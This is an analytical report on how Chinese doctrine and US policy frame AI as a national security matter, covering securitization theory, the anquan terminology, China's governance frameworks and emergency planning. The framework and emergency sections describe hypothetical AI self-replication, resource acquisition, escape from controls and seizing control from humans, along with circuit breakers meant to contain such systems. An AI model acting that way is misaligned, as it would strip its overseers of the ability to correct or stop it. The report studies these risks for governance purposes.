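# AI as a National Security Matter in Chinese Doctrine and US Policy

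## What does it mean to treat AI as a national security matter?

China and the United States both govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) partly as a matter of national security. The Chinese Communist Party places AI under the holistic national security concept, a doctrine Xi Jinping set out in 2014 that brings many policy fields under one idea of security. The doctrine's foundation is political security, meaning the security of Party rule and the socialist system. In the United States, President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, in October 2024. President Donald Trump's administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025, and in June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, NSPM-11.

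Scientists and some officials in both countries also worry about catastrophic harm from AI that helps someone kill very large numbers of people or that humans can no longer control. It is an open question whether treating AI as a national security matter makes a government more or less likely to prevent such harm. The question is difficult partly because "security" has a broad meaning in English, and the Chinese word for it also means "safety".

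### Securitization

In political science, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that others accept urgent or exceptional measures. Scholars at a peace research institute in Copenhagen coined the term at the end of the Cold War, and Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde developed it into a full theory in *Security* (1998). They were less interested in whether a danger is real than in how people come to treat it as a security problem. They drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some sentences perform actions instead of describing them, as when saying "I do" at a wedding makes a marriage. Similarly, a minister who declares that a technology threatens the nation's survival changes what the government may do, provided that people accept the claim.

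*Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, describes securitization as a sequence. First, a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a political leader, a ministry or a lobby group, declares that an issue threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing to be protected. The referent object is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a national identity, the planet's climate, a form of government or a ruling ideology. Protecting the last two is close to what Chinese doctrine means by political security. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, exceptional measures follow, such as secrecy, special powers, force or the suspension of normal rules.

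Anyone can claim that AI threatens national survival. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) calls such a claim a "securitizing move" and reserves "securitization" for a claim that the relevant audience has accepted. A speech or strategy paper is therefore evidence only of a move until somebody shows who accepted the claim and what they then allowed.

It is hard to show that an audience has accepted something as a security matter. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the field, criticizes the original theory for giving only vague criteria for acceptance. A change in policy might be a sign of it, but policies change by degrees, and nobody has said how much change is enough. There may also be several audiences, each able to give a different kind of support. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the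 British public, but the vote in Parliament gave him the formal mandate he needed.

For AI in the United States the plausible audiences include Congress, the courts and the companies that build the models. China's are less obvious. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government securitizes AI to mobilize local governments, firms, intellectuals and the general public. On that account the audience is mostly the people who have to carry the policy out. (Scholars still debate whether a theory modelled on Western democracies travels this well, as the blog Duck of Minerva notes.)

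The Copenhagen scholars did not see securitization as a good thing. Wæver criticized the assumption that more security is always better, because a security label lets leaders increase their control and limits debate. He preferred to return issues to ordinary political bargaining. Some critics reply that certain dangers, including the climate crisis, are so grave that governments should securitize them. The same disagreement applies to AI. People who fear a catastrophe may want preventing it to be an emergency priority, but the emergency powers would go to security agencies that also have other aims.

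### Securitization and ordinary risk regulation

Governments also deal with many lethal dangers without describing them as threats to survival, so a death toll does not determine how they treat a danger. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, compares road traffic with terrorism. Traffic kills far more people each year, yet most societies accept those deaths as a fact of life, while governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and war.

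*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a scheme that helps to sort American texts on AI. In threat-based securitization, an adversary endangers something valued, and the response is defence by exceptional means. In risk-based securitization, conditions could lead to harm, and the response is precaution through monitoring, safety margins and better governance. This is much closer to the everyday work of a food or aviation regulator. In normal politics, the issue is one good among others, to trade off against cost or convenience. Only the threat-based kind is securitization by the strict 1998 standard, and the word has that sense from here on.

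They then coded twenty-five documents and statements from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Passages about regulation overlapped with talk of "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. In their coding, Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was mainly risk-based. The counts suggest that passages mentioning an adversary tend not to discuss regulation, but the sample is small and mixes newspapers with official papers. It also predates the second Trump administration's policy, so it doesn't show current attitudes in Washington.

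### One danger under three framings

Suppose a criminal group uses a general-purpose AI model to find a flaw in software that hospitals and water utilities rely on, and to write the code that exploits it.

A consumer regulator could treat this as a product fault. On that view, the developer should have prevented what the model did, and the people to protect are customers and bystanders. The response requires no special powers. The developer tightens the model's refusals and tests the next version harder before release, the software vendor patches the flaw, and the courts decide who pays. Anyone can object that stricter refusals also obstruct honest security researchers, and argue about where the balance should lie.

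The head of an intelligence agency might instead describe the same event by warning that a hostile government could use such a model to shut down the power grid in a crisis. The referent object is now the state, and there is an enemy. The remedy moves out of public view, with classified tests, limits on who may use the model, and safeguards against foreign theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Unlike in a product recall, the state will also want the dangerous capability for its own cyber forces while denying it to the rival.

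A group of scientists might instead say that models of this kind could escape anyone's control and disable systems that every country depends on. Theorists use the term macrosecuritization when the referent object, the thing to be protected, is humanity or something of similar reach. In this framing, there is either no enemy or the technology is treated as one. The remedy is to set limits on every developer, including a country's own, with common tests and warnings shared between rivals. This conflicts with the intelligence agency's remedy, because a government cannot easily share test results that it classified to keep them from its competitors. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the humanity framing dominant, though not universal, among US technical and scientific organisations, and they warn that competition between states can undermine the coordination it requires.

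Real policies rarely fit one category neatly. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI is mostly written in the language of a threat to the state. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a one-page summary from the House Republican Policy Committee, lists defence against external threats and the protection of American technology from foreign adversaries. The order sets up classified testing of models' cyber capabilities but, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. It therefore uses secrecy, a typical exceptional measure, without compulsion. By the 1998 test, the order is a securitizing move with a largely ordinary remedy, which would be missed by judging it on its vocabulary alone.

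### Why "AI safety" and "AI security" can be one phrase in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so *rengong zhineng anquan* can mean "AI safety", "AI security" or both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) urges Chinese engineers to stop using one word for both and distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns harm that something in the surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car has a safety problem if poor sensors make it misread the road. It has a security problem if an attacker tampers with its software, and this becomes a safety problem when the car endangers others on the road.

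Zhao worries that, in practice, reviewers may overlook security because *anquan* means both safety and security. A car maker might claim to have dealt with every identified hazard, but that claim fails if an attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and alters how the car perceives obstacles. If the file uses only the word *anquan*, reviewers may ask whether the hazard list is complete and never ask for evidence about the signature check. Zhao proposes *anbao*, a word already used for guarding people and premises, as the technical term for security. Established laws and standards would keep their names.

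English speakers distinguish "safety" from "security", at least when renaming institutions. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasize national security and criminal misuse. The old and new names would be the same in Chinese if both words were translated as *anquan*.

Translators have to render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security", and they don't always make the same choice. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) is a draft from China's main standards committee for the field. Its drafters used "security" in their own English title, but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology changed the word to "safety" because the draft dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate sabotage.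 That is reasonable, but the draft also covers how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system. A politically unwelcome answer is neither an accident in the engineer's sense nor an attack on the system, so *anquan* here also means protecting political order, which Zhao's engineering distinction leaves out.

This ambiguity has already led to a dispute over a pledge on *anquan* ("AI safety and security" in the English version) that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, saw the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville responded in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to a standard whose list of risks begins with breaches of "core socialist values". Both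 may be right, since the phrase can have both meanings. Readers can tell which meaning a text's drafters intended only by looking at what it requires in detail.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure the difference by counting which words occur close together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most closely associated with "stability", while in the American ones "safety" was associated with "robustness" and "reliability". The contrast is real, but the method probably exaggerates it, because *anquan* also means "security", while the American figures cover only "safety".

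### Catastrophic-risk safety and frontier models

Because "AI safety" can mean so many things, a narrower term is useful. Catastrophic-risk safety means work to prevent mass-casualty misuse of AI and loss of human control over it. An example of misuse is a terrorist group getting help from a model to make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot correct or stop. In Zhao's terms, misuse is a matter of security and loss of control is a matter of safety, so this definition covers both sides of the English distinction. It excludes political content, bias, privacy and jobs, though these also matter.

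Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also found both halves of this idea in a Chinese document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is non-binding guidance from September 2025. The framework's referent object, the thing it aims to protect, is harder to identify. China Daily reported a commentary on the website of China's internet regulator in which the researcher Wang Yingchun described the framework's purpose as guarding national security, social stability and long-term survival.

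A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the best performance of its time. The definition is relative, so a model can leave the frontier when better ones appear. Since June 2026, US policy has also had a narrower category, the "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set its threshold using classified tests of cyber capability, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. A frontier model that is excellent at biology but poor at hacking could therefore fall outside the category.

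### The main texts, 2014–2026

The American texts have replaced one another faster than the Chinese ones. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) entirely replaced NSM-25, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* record. Newer versions of Chinese texts have mostly built on older ones, as with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*. Several Chinese entries are statements of doctrine or guidance without the force of law. For example, Xi placed AI safety within the national security framework at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported.

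| Date | State | Text | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | China | Xi Jinping's speech on the holistic national security concept | Current doctrine |
| July 2015 | China | National Security Law | In force |
| July 2023 | China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force |
| October 2023 | China | Draft basic safety requirements for generative AI services | Superseded by a later version |
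| October 2023 | US | Executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Revoked January 2025 |
| September 2024 | China | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Superseded by version 2.0 |
| 24 October 2024 | US | National security memorandum NSM-25 | Rescinded 5 June 2026 |
| 28 February 2025 | China | Politburo study session on building a safer China | Party guidance, not law |
| March 2025 | China | National standards on the safety of generative AI | In force since 1 November 2025 |
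| May 2025 | China | White paper on national security | Current statement of policy, not law |
| July 2025 | US | AI Action Plan | Current policy plan, not law |
| September 2025 | China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Current, not binding |
| 2 June 2026 | US | Executive order on advanced AI innovation and security | In force |
| 5 June 2026 | US | National security presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | In force |
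| 29 September 2026 | US | Order that adopts "Super Intelligence" as the executive branch's term for AI | In force |

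## Where does China's holistic national security concept place AI?

AI is now one of twenty fields of national security in Chinese doctrine. Political security, another of the twenty, ranks above the rest. AI was not on the list when Xi Jinping announced the doctrine in 2014. Party leaders have since treated it both as a technology that China must master and as a source of danger, and they have avoided saying which concern takes priority when the two conflict.

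### People's security, political security and national interests

Xi presented the concept on 15 April 2014 at the first meeting of the National Security Commission, which the Party set up to centralize security work. According to Xi's *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), the official English summary of the speech, the people's security is the "ultimate goal", political security the "fundamental task" and economic security the "foundation". Military, cultural and public security help guarantee these, and China should also promote international security.

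English versions of this formula are confusing because translators have used "foundation" for two different Chinese words: *genben* ("root"), which describes the role of political security, and *jichu* ("base"), which describes that of economic security. DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), a translation of the law that put Xi's formula into statute, uses "foundation" for political security and "basis" for economic security.

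The law defines national security as a condition in which certain interests face no danger from inside or outside the country, and the capacity to maintain that condition. The political regime comes first among those interests, ahead of sovereignty, territory and the people's welfare. Zheng Shuna, a member of the legislature's standing committee, told reporters that China was under pressure both to defend its sovereignty and development abroad and to maintain political security and social stability at home, according to the news report *Chinese law broadens national security to include internet, space, domestic 'threats'*.

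Henan University's *A Holistic View of National Security* explains that national interests entered the formula in October 2017, when a Party Congress declared them supreme. The government's May 2025 white paper, published in a bilingual edition by Foreign Languages Press as *China’s National Security in the New Era*, makes the people's security the purpose, political security the root, and national interests the criterion for judging what to do.

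The white paper's section on political security is headed "Taking Political Security as the Primary Goal", and its list of China's core interests starts with state power and puts the people's wellbeing fifth. This seems to conflict with the wording above, which looks like a ranking with the people at the top. The government argues that no conflict can arise, because the Party, the people and the country form "an inseparable whole", and that without political security China would fall apart and the people would lose the most.

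Political security could conflict with public safety. Suppose officials learn that a popular Chinese model has helped someone make a dangerous pathogen. An immediate public warning would protect residents, but it could cause panic and expose official failures. The white paper tells officials to stop non-political risks from becoming political ones, and to plan security in every other field with political security in mind. An official could follow that instruction by fixing the model quickly or by keeping the story quiet.

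Political security and safety from catastrophic risks still overlap a good deal. A disaster that killed thousands would damage the Party's standing, so its leaders have a selfish reason to prevent one. The doctrine gives them much less reason to publish information about near misses, which other developers and countries would need in order to learn from them.

### From eleven fields to twenty

In 2014 Xi named eleven fields: political, homeland, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. AI would have come under science and technology or information. The 2025 list has twenty fields, and AI is one of them. It also replaces information with cyberspace and adds finance, food, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and data. The Standard's *The Holistic View of National Security*, a teaching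 summary from Hong Kong, condenses the doctrine into one overall goal, five elements, five pairs of relationships and those twenty fields.

The government can keep adding to the list. Article 34 of the 2015 law allows the state to develop its security tasks as economic and social needs change, and the white paper describes the scope as adjusting "dynamically". The law's chapter on security tasks never mentions AI, but its general duties are broad enough to cover it:

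- Enterprises and citizens all have a duty to safeguard national security (Article 11).
- The state must develop important technologies that are indigenous and "controllable" (Article 24).
- The state must make core network technology secure, prevent hacking, and punish the spread of "unlawful or harmful information" (Article 25).
- The state must prepare plans, assess risks regularly and issue early warnings (Articles 55 to 57).
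- Officials review foreign investments, key technologies and online products that may affect national security (Article 59).

Article 25 reflects China's broad concept of network security. It covers hacking and infrastructure, as an engineer in another country would expect, but it also makes spreading harmful information a security offence. China's content rules for AI models likewise treat harmful information as a security problem.

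The Party directs all of this security work, as Article 4 requires. Xi later told the commission to build "a loyal and reliable national security force", according to China Daily's *Ensure Absolute Party Leadership over National Security* (2021).

In the white paper's short passage on AI, the government says that new technologies are developing faster than the means of governing them, which creates problems of security, social governance and ethics. It says it has responded by building a system to regulate and assess "AI safety and security", the English edition's translation of *anquan*. The passage doesn't single out mass-casualty misuse or loss of control. Elsewhere the government warns that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring risks that are hard to predict and could reshape the global balance of security. This warning could refer to a rival's military advantage as easily as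 to a model that nobody can control.

### Development and security together

The doctrine requires officials to plan development and security together. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. The white paper makes high-quality development the "primary task" and national security the "top priority", so it gives no guidance to an official who has to choose between them.

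The rule supports arguments for both delaying and releasing AI models. A regulator who wants to delay a risky model can point out that development is impossible without security. A ministry that wants it released can cite another line from the white paper, which Foreign Languages Press translates as "stagnation leads to insecurity". The original Chinese is stronger and describes a lack of development as the greatest insecurity. The outcome probably depends on what senior leaders want at the time, so their statements about AI are better evidence of priorities than the rule is.

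The two language versions also differ on how vulnerable China is. In a paragraph on risks at home, the Chinese text admits that other countries still have a hold over China in some key core technologies and that the economic recovery is not yet solid. The English version of the paragraph omits both admissions and begins with natural disasters, accidents and crime. Elsewhere, both versions call for breakthroughs in high-end chips and early planning in AI.

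### The charge that others overstretch security

In the white paper, the government also accuses certain countries of waging tariff, trade, technology and information wars against China in the name of security. It opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and the abuse of export controls, unilateral sanctions and long-arm jurisdiction (applying one country's laws to conduct in another). For AI, American restrictions on advanced chips are an obvious example of the measures it opposes.

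This complaint is awkward for China, whose own security concept covers twenty fields. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) notes that some observers call China's approach the "securitisation of everything". The government responds that a broad view of security differs from an excessive one, and that China does not seek absolute security. On this view, a state can treat food, data and AI as security matters without using them as an excuse to hold back its neighbours.

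That distinction is reasonable, but the white paper gives no neutral way to apply it. The Chinese government says its own export controls, investment reviews and counter-espionage law target only conduct that threatens China's legitimate interests. A US official could defend the US chip restrictions in the same way. The complaint is fair to the extent that security claims can hide commercial aims, but it applies to both countries.

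### How AI entered the leadership's security agenda

On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a Party meeting on national security. The official summary, as quoted in Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), called in one sentence for the protection of political security and for better "security governance" of internet data and AI. The sentence doesn't explain how the two tasks are connected, so it doesn't show that the leadership saw AI as a threat to Party rule. It does show that AI was now a concern of the security leadership as well as of the science and industry ministries.

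The summary also called for readiness for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". This was about national security in general, so it is weak evidence of concern about an AI catastrophe. A Beijing Youth Daily report, which the Associated Press also quoted, is more useful because it described a call to assess AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

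By coincidence, hundreds of scientists and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman, signed a statement on the same day that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement concerned humanity as a whole, while the Chinese reports referred to the people's interests and the nation.

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting at which it traditionally sets the direction of economic and institutional reform. The plenum's decision briefly called for a system to supervise AI safety. This call appears in the part on national security, within a passage on public safety that also covers food, medicines and biosecurity. A different part covers AI as an industry to promote. AI safety therefore comes under national security in the decision, but the surrounding measures resemble ordinary risk regulation more than an emergency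 response to an enemy.

The Politburo then held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, only its second on the subject, after one in October 2018. At these sessions, an outside expert gives a lecture, the members discuss it and Xi makes a speech. The public record of the 2025 session is a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), cited here in a translation from Georgetown University.

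Most of the summary concerns self-reliance and applications. Xi said that China had to face its gaps directly, concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software, and build a system of AI hardware and software under its own control. He wanted the state to mobilize national resources for this, and companies to lead innovation together with universities, research institutes and users. He also wanted companies to apply AI in both traditional and new industries. Support would include tax policy, government procurement, computing infrastructure, shared data and AI education at every stage of study.

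Xi devoted one paragraph to risk, saying that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with its opportunities. He said China should speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and build systems for monitoring the technology, giving early warning and responding to emergencies. The aim was to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, three qualities also listed in the 2023 report. Technical frameworks and emergency plans put some of this into practice. He then turned to international cooperation and called for global governance frameworks and standards "at an early date".

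Only one of the six paragraphs reporting Xi's speech is mainly about risk. Counting paragraphs in a press summary is a crude measure, but the headline also stresses self-reliance and applications. Still, the paragraph on risk includes a call for specific institutions, and monitoring and emergency response would help against a catastrophe whatever the leaders had in mind.

The summary never uses the terms "national security" or "political security", although Xi had placed AI safety within the national security framework two months earlier, at a session on building a safer China. The leadership seems to choose its vocabulary to suit the occasion, presenting AI as a risk to manage at a meeting about security and mainly as a technology in which China must become strong at a meeting about AI.

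### The 15th Five-Year Plan

At its annual session in March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national goals for 2026 to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes the plan as the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

China's five-year plan presents technological dominance as a core national security goal, according to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026). On that reading, the danger is that China will lack the best technology or depend on a rival for it. Better domestic chips would not solve the separate problem of a model that behaves dangerously. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI and unmanned and autonomous systems.

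MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a promise of "extraordinary measures" to support AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. The phrase recalls the exceptional measures of securitization theory, but it may mean only unusually large funding and close attention from top leaders, which states often give favoured industries without suspending any rules.

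Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document in China to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. People in Washington still argue about whether Beijing is racing to build AGI. One mention can't settle the question, since a government might name AGI in order to pursue it, prepare for it or guard against it.

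### Does Beijing securitize AI to mobilize the country?

Zeng argued in 2021 that Beijing frames AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traced this to China's historical anxieties about technology and the regime's concern for its own security, and said great-power competition added to both. He also predicted that security language might persuade people at home but could push policy in an inward-looking, nationalistic direction that would harm China's AI industry and its ambition to lead.

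Later events broadly support the claim about mobilization. China's 2017 AI plan told local governments to develop new AI industries and build industrial parks, but according to Bartley, local officials prioritized the economic potential and neglected Beijing's aims in defence and global competition. From 2022 Beijing imposed more coordination, and in July 2025 Xi publicly criticized "reckless investment" by local governments in strategic industries. He also denounced officials who pursued ambitious projects to win promotion and then avoided blame when the projects failed.

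Local governments certainly mobilized, but it is less clear that they were responding to a threat. The prospect of economic growth and promotion would have been enough to make a mayor want an AI park. Companies' motives are just as unclear. They have a legal duty to safeguard national security, so their cooperation doesn't show whether they accept that China's survival depends on AI. This is a problem for any application of securitization theory to China, because the theory requires an audience that could have refused.

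The April 2025 speech only partly fits Zeng's argument. Xi addressed almost exactly the groups that Zeng listed, including enterprises, researchers and society as a whole, but he appealed to them mostly with opportunity: a huge market, plentiful data and the chance to win superiority. The white paper, published the following month, has much more about hostile forces and technology wars, so Zeng's account explains it better.

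The white paper's admission about core technologies supports Zeng's point about anxiety as a cause. So does openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* (2026), an essay that links Chinese enthusiasm for AI to memories of poverty and national humiliation. But the mood may be changing. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech, recalls that five years ago Chinese science policymakers mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. Many researchers found the new plan confident. If anxiety were the main cause, security language should have softened as confidence grew, but reporting on the plan suggests it hasn't. Competition with the United States, which Zeng treated as an additional cause, now looks more important than he allowed.

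The evidence on the drawbacks of securitization is mixed. Bartley believes the initial results show securitization working, but his figures on chips are less encouraging: China aimed to meet 70 per cent of its own semiconductor needs by 2025, but estimates in 2024 put it at about 30 per cent and about US$1 trillion short of the investment it needed. The white paper promises to keep opening the economy to foreign trade and investment, so the inward turn that Zeng feared is not official policy.

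It is also unclear how much of the turn towards domestic technology was Beijing's choice. Bartley argues that central planners tightened control of AI infrastructure after American export bans, once it was clear that subsidies to industry and local governments could not replace the missing chips. Those bans would have pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers however their government described AI.

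## What do China's security rules say about catastrophic AI risk?

Since 2024, Chinese authorities have named loss of control and AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction as dangers, but mostly in non-binding guidance. Their binding rules on AI deal mainly with political content, personal rights, and network and data security. A company cannot offer its model to the public if it fails the assessments behind those rules, but ignoring the guidance on biological weapons carries no penalty by itself.

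### The first AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance that the standards committee TC260 first published in September 2024. The first version lists weapons under the misuse of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. TC260 warned that AI was "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. Loss of control comes last, under ethics, where the framework describes the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans".

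The same list of safety risks also includes very different concerns, namely threats to "ideological security" and supply chain disruption from other countries' export restrictions on chips and software. Under this broad definition, a Chinese official's complaint about US chip restrictions counts as a statement about AI safety.

The remedies for weapons risks are fairly concrete. Developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training, and companies should remove features that users might abuse and trace what a system ends up doing. There is much less on loss of control. The list of technical remedies for it has two items, one about discrimination and one about emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors. Emergency controls would help if a power company's system malfunctioned, but they would be little use against a system that had escaped them.

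TC260 also suggested registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold, but gave no figure for it. This would have been close to a rule for frontier models, because it would have selected systems by capability rather than audience.

### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed

TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025 with the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the drafters said they updated it because AI had progressed "beyond expectation". They were referring to reasoning models and small, capable models that anyone can download.

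Preventing loss of control became one of the framework's governing principles. The framework now states that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and end up "vying with humanity for control". The rest of that passage, on AI acquiring resources, replicating itself and becoming self-aware, closely follows version 1.0. The remedies changed more than the description of the risk. Sheehan and Singer point to circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and to a principle that humans should keep the final decision.

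The framework explains how a model might help a terrorist with weapons. The model's training data may contain basic knowledge about such weapons, and retrieval tools let it look up further documents while it answers. One remedy, already in version 1.0, is again to exclude sensitive data from training. This does not address retrieval, since a model with a search tool can fetch what its developer left out.

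There is a similar gap for open models. The drafters warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models", but their only proposal was to better assess the flaws that spread from one model to the next. Sheehan and Singer find this response unsatisfying. A circuit breaker also doesn't help much once other people have their own copies of the model.

Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Ten days after the release, TC260 began recruiting organizations to draft a national standard on grading. Such a standard could turn a general worry about powerful models into a specific duty, but only if it includes tests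 for determining a model's grade.

Before testing AI systems for loss of control, a regulator would have to choose what the term means. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. The glossary distinguishes a system that no longer runs according to rules or human wishes from one that people can no longer operate or manage. A model that does not follow an instruction but can still be shut off is out of control only in the first sense. In the English versions of the framework, the phrase also covers the spread of weapons knowledge and ordinary failures in sectors such as finance and transport.

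The framework matters even though it is voluntary. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is domestic, and they note that within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 had mapped out standards to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. That speed is encouraging, but the priorities are less so. Most of China's binding rules so far have been driven by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, which is one of nearly thirty risks in version 2.0.

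AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, covered version 3.0, the successor to version 2.0, on 23 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, the newsletter had reported that China's AI regulator was warning of risks from loss of control and from the combination of AI and biology. That warning is not a rule, but it counts for more than one from a standards committee because the regulator can write rules.

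### AI in the national emergency response plan

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency response plan in February 2025. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) emphasize that the plan lists AI safety alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes.

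The Chinese text, printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), supports a weaker conclusion. AI safety appears once, in a list of matters that local governments and ministries should monitor. The list also includes plant pests, food safety and unusual financial movements, so being on it doesn't show that anyone expects AI to cause deaths on the scale of an earthquake. AI is also missing from the plan's four categories of emergency: natural disasters, accidents, public health events, and social security events such as terrorism.

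Officials would therefore have to classify an AI emergency by its effects. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the National Health Commission would handle the health response and the Ministry of Public Security would coordinate the response to the attack. If a model broke into computer networks, the CAC would coordinate the response. The CAC would probably also handle a model that copied itself from one data centre to another, although the plan does not cover that case.

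The plan's duties fall mainly on officials. An organization where an emergency occurs must contain it and report truthfully to the local authorities. Those authorities may not delay, falsify or conceal reports, and they must immediately pass on anything that could become a major emergency. For extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous, officials must raise the level of response decisively. Those who break the rules are held accountable under state law and Party regulations. Officials can also be held accountable if they never prepared an emergency plan or held regular drills.

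The plan also partly settles whether officials would tell the public that a model had helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, which the broader doctrine leaves open. They would have to publish brief information promptly and normally hold a press conference within 24 hours. In a national emergency, either the national command body or the Party's Central Propaganda Department organizes the announcements with the lead ministry. The public would therefore hear something, but perhaps not the technical details that other developers need. A near miss might not trigger these rules.

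### The four phases and the proposal to add tests

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, roughly prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. For an earthquake, prevention roughly means building codes and drills, monitoring means seismic sensors, response means rescue teams, and recovery means rebuilding and an inquiry.

In September 2025 TC260 applied the same phases to generative AI in a non-binding guide for service providers. It asks them to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and review their performance afterwards. The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity, based on the importance of the affected services or data, business losses and social harm. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of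 sensitive personal data as an example of the second. A mass-casualty attack would presumably reach the top level too. But a provider that bases its monitoring on these examples would look for misinformation and leaks, and could miss a user asking about pathogens.

In an academic paper, not a Chinese policy document, Zhang and colleagues propose filling that gap with tests for dangerous capabilities. They first circulated the paper in November 2025 and published a revised version at a conference in June 2026. They start from the frontier safety policies that several American companies already have, in which a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if its model becomes able to do specific dangerous things.

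For biological weapons, for example, the developer would use the prevention phase to define a threshold, such as making it much easier for an amateur to produce a harmful agent, and decide what to do if a model crosses it. It might filter more strictly, restrict access or not release the model publicly. In the monitoring phase, the developer would regularly test its models with exam questions, multi-step tasks, and studies that compare people who have the model with people who have only other tools. It would also watch for suspicious user requests.

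If an emergency happened anyway, the developer would withdraw the model and report to the authorities. Companies that rent out computing power could cut off a model's access to their hardware if it was spreading by itself. During recovery, investigators would look for the causes without assigning blame, and companies would rehearse their responses to similar cases.

The proposal would become binding through China's existing registration system. Under a 2025 national standard, providers of public AI services prepare safety documents and test their models for 31 risks before release. Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy to the documents and catastrophic-risk tests to the assessment. They suggest a set of tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has already developed. The proposal also has a precedent in a February 2024 draft of the standard, which directed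 providers to pay attention to self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons.

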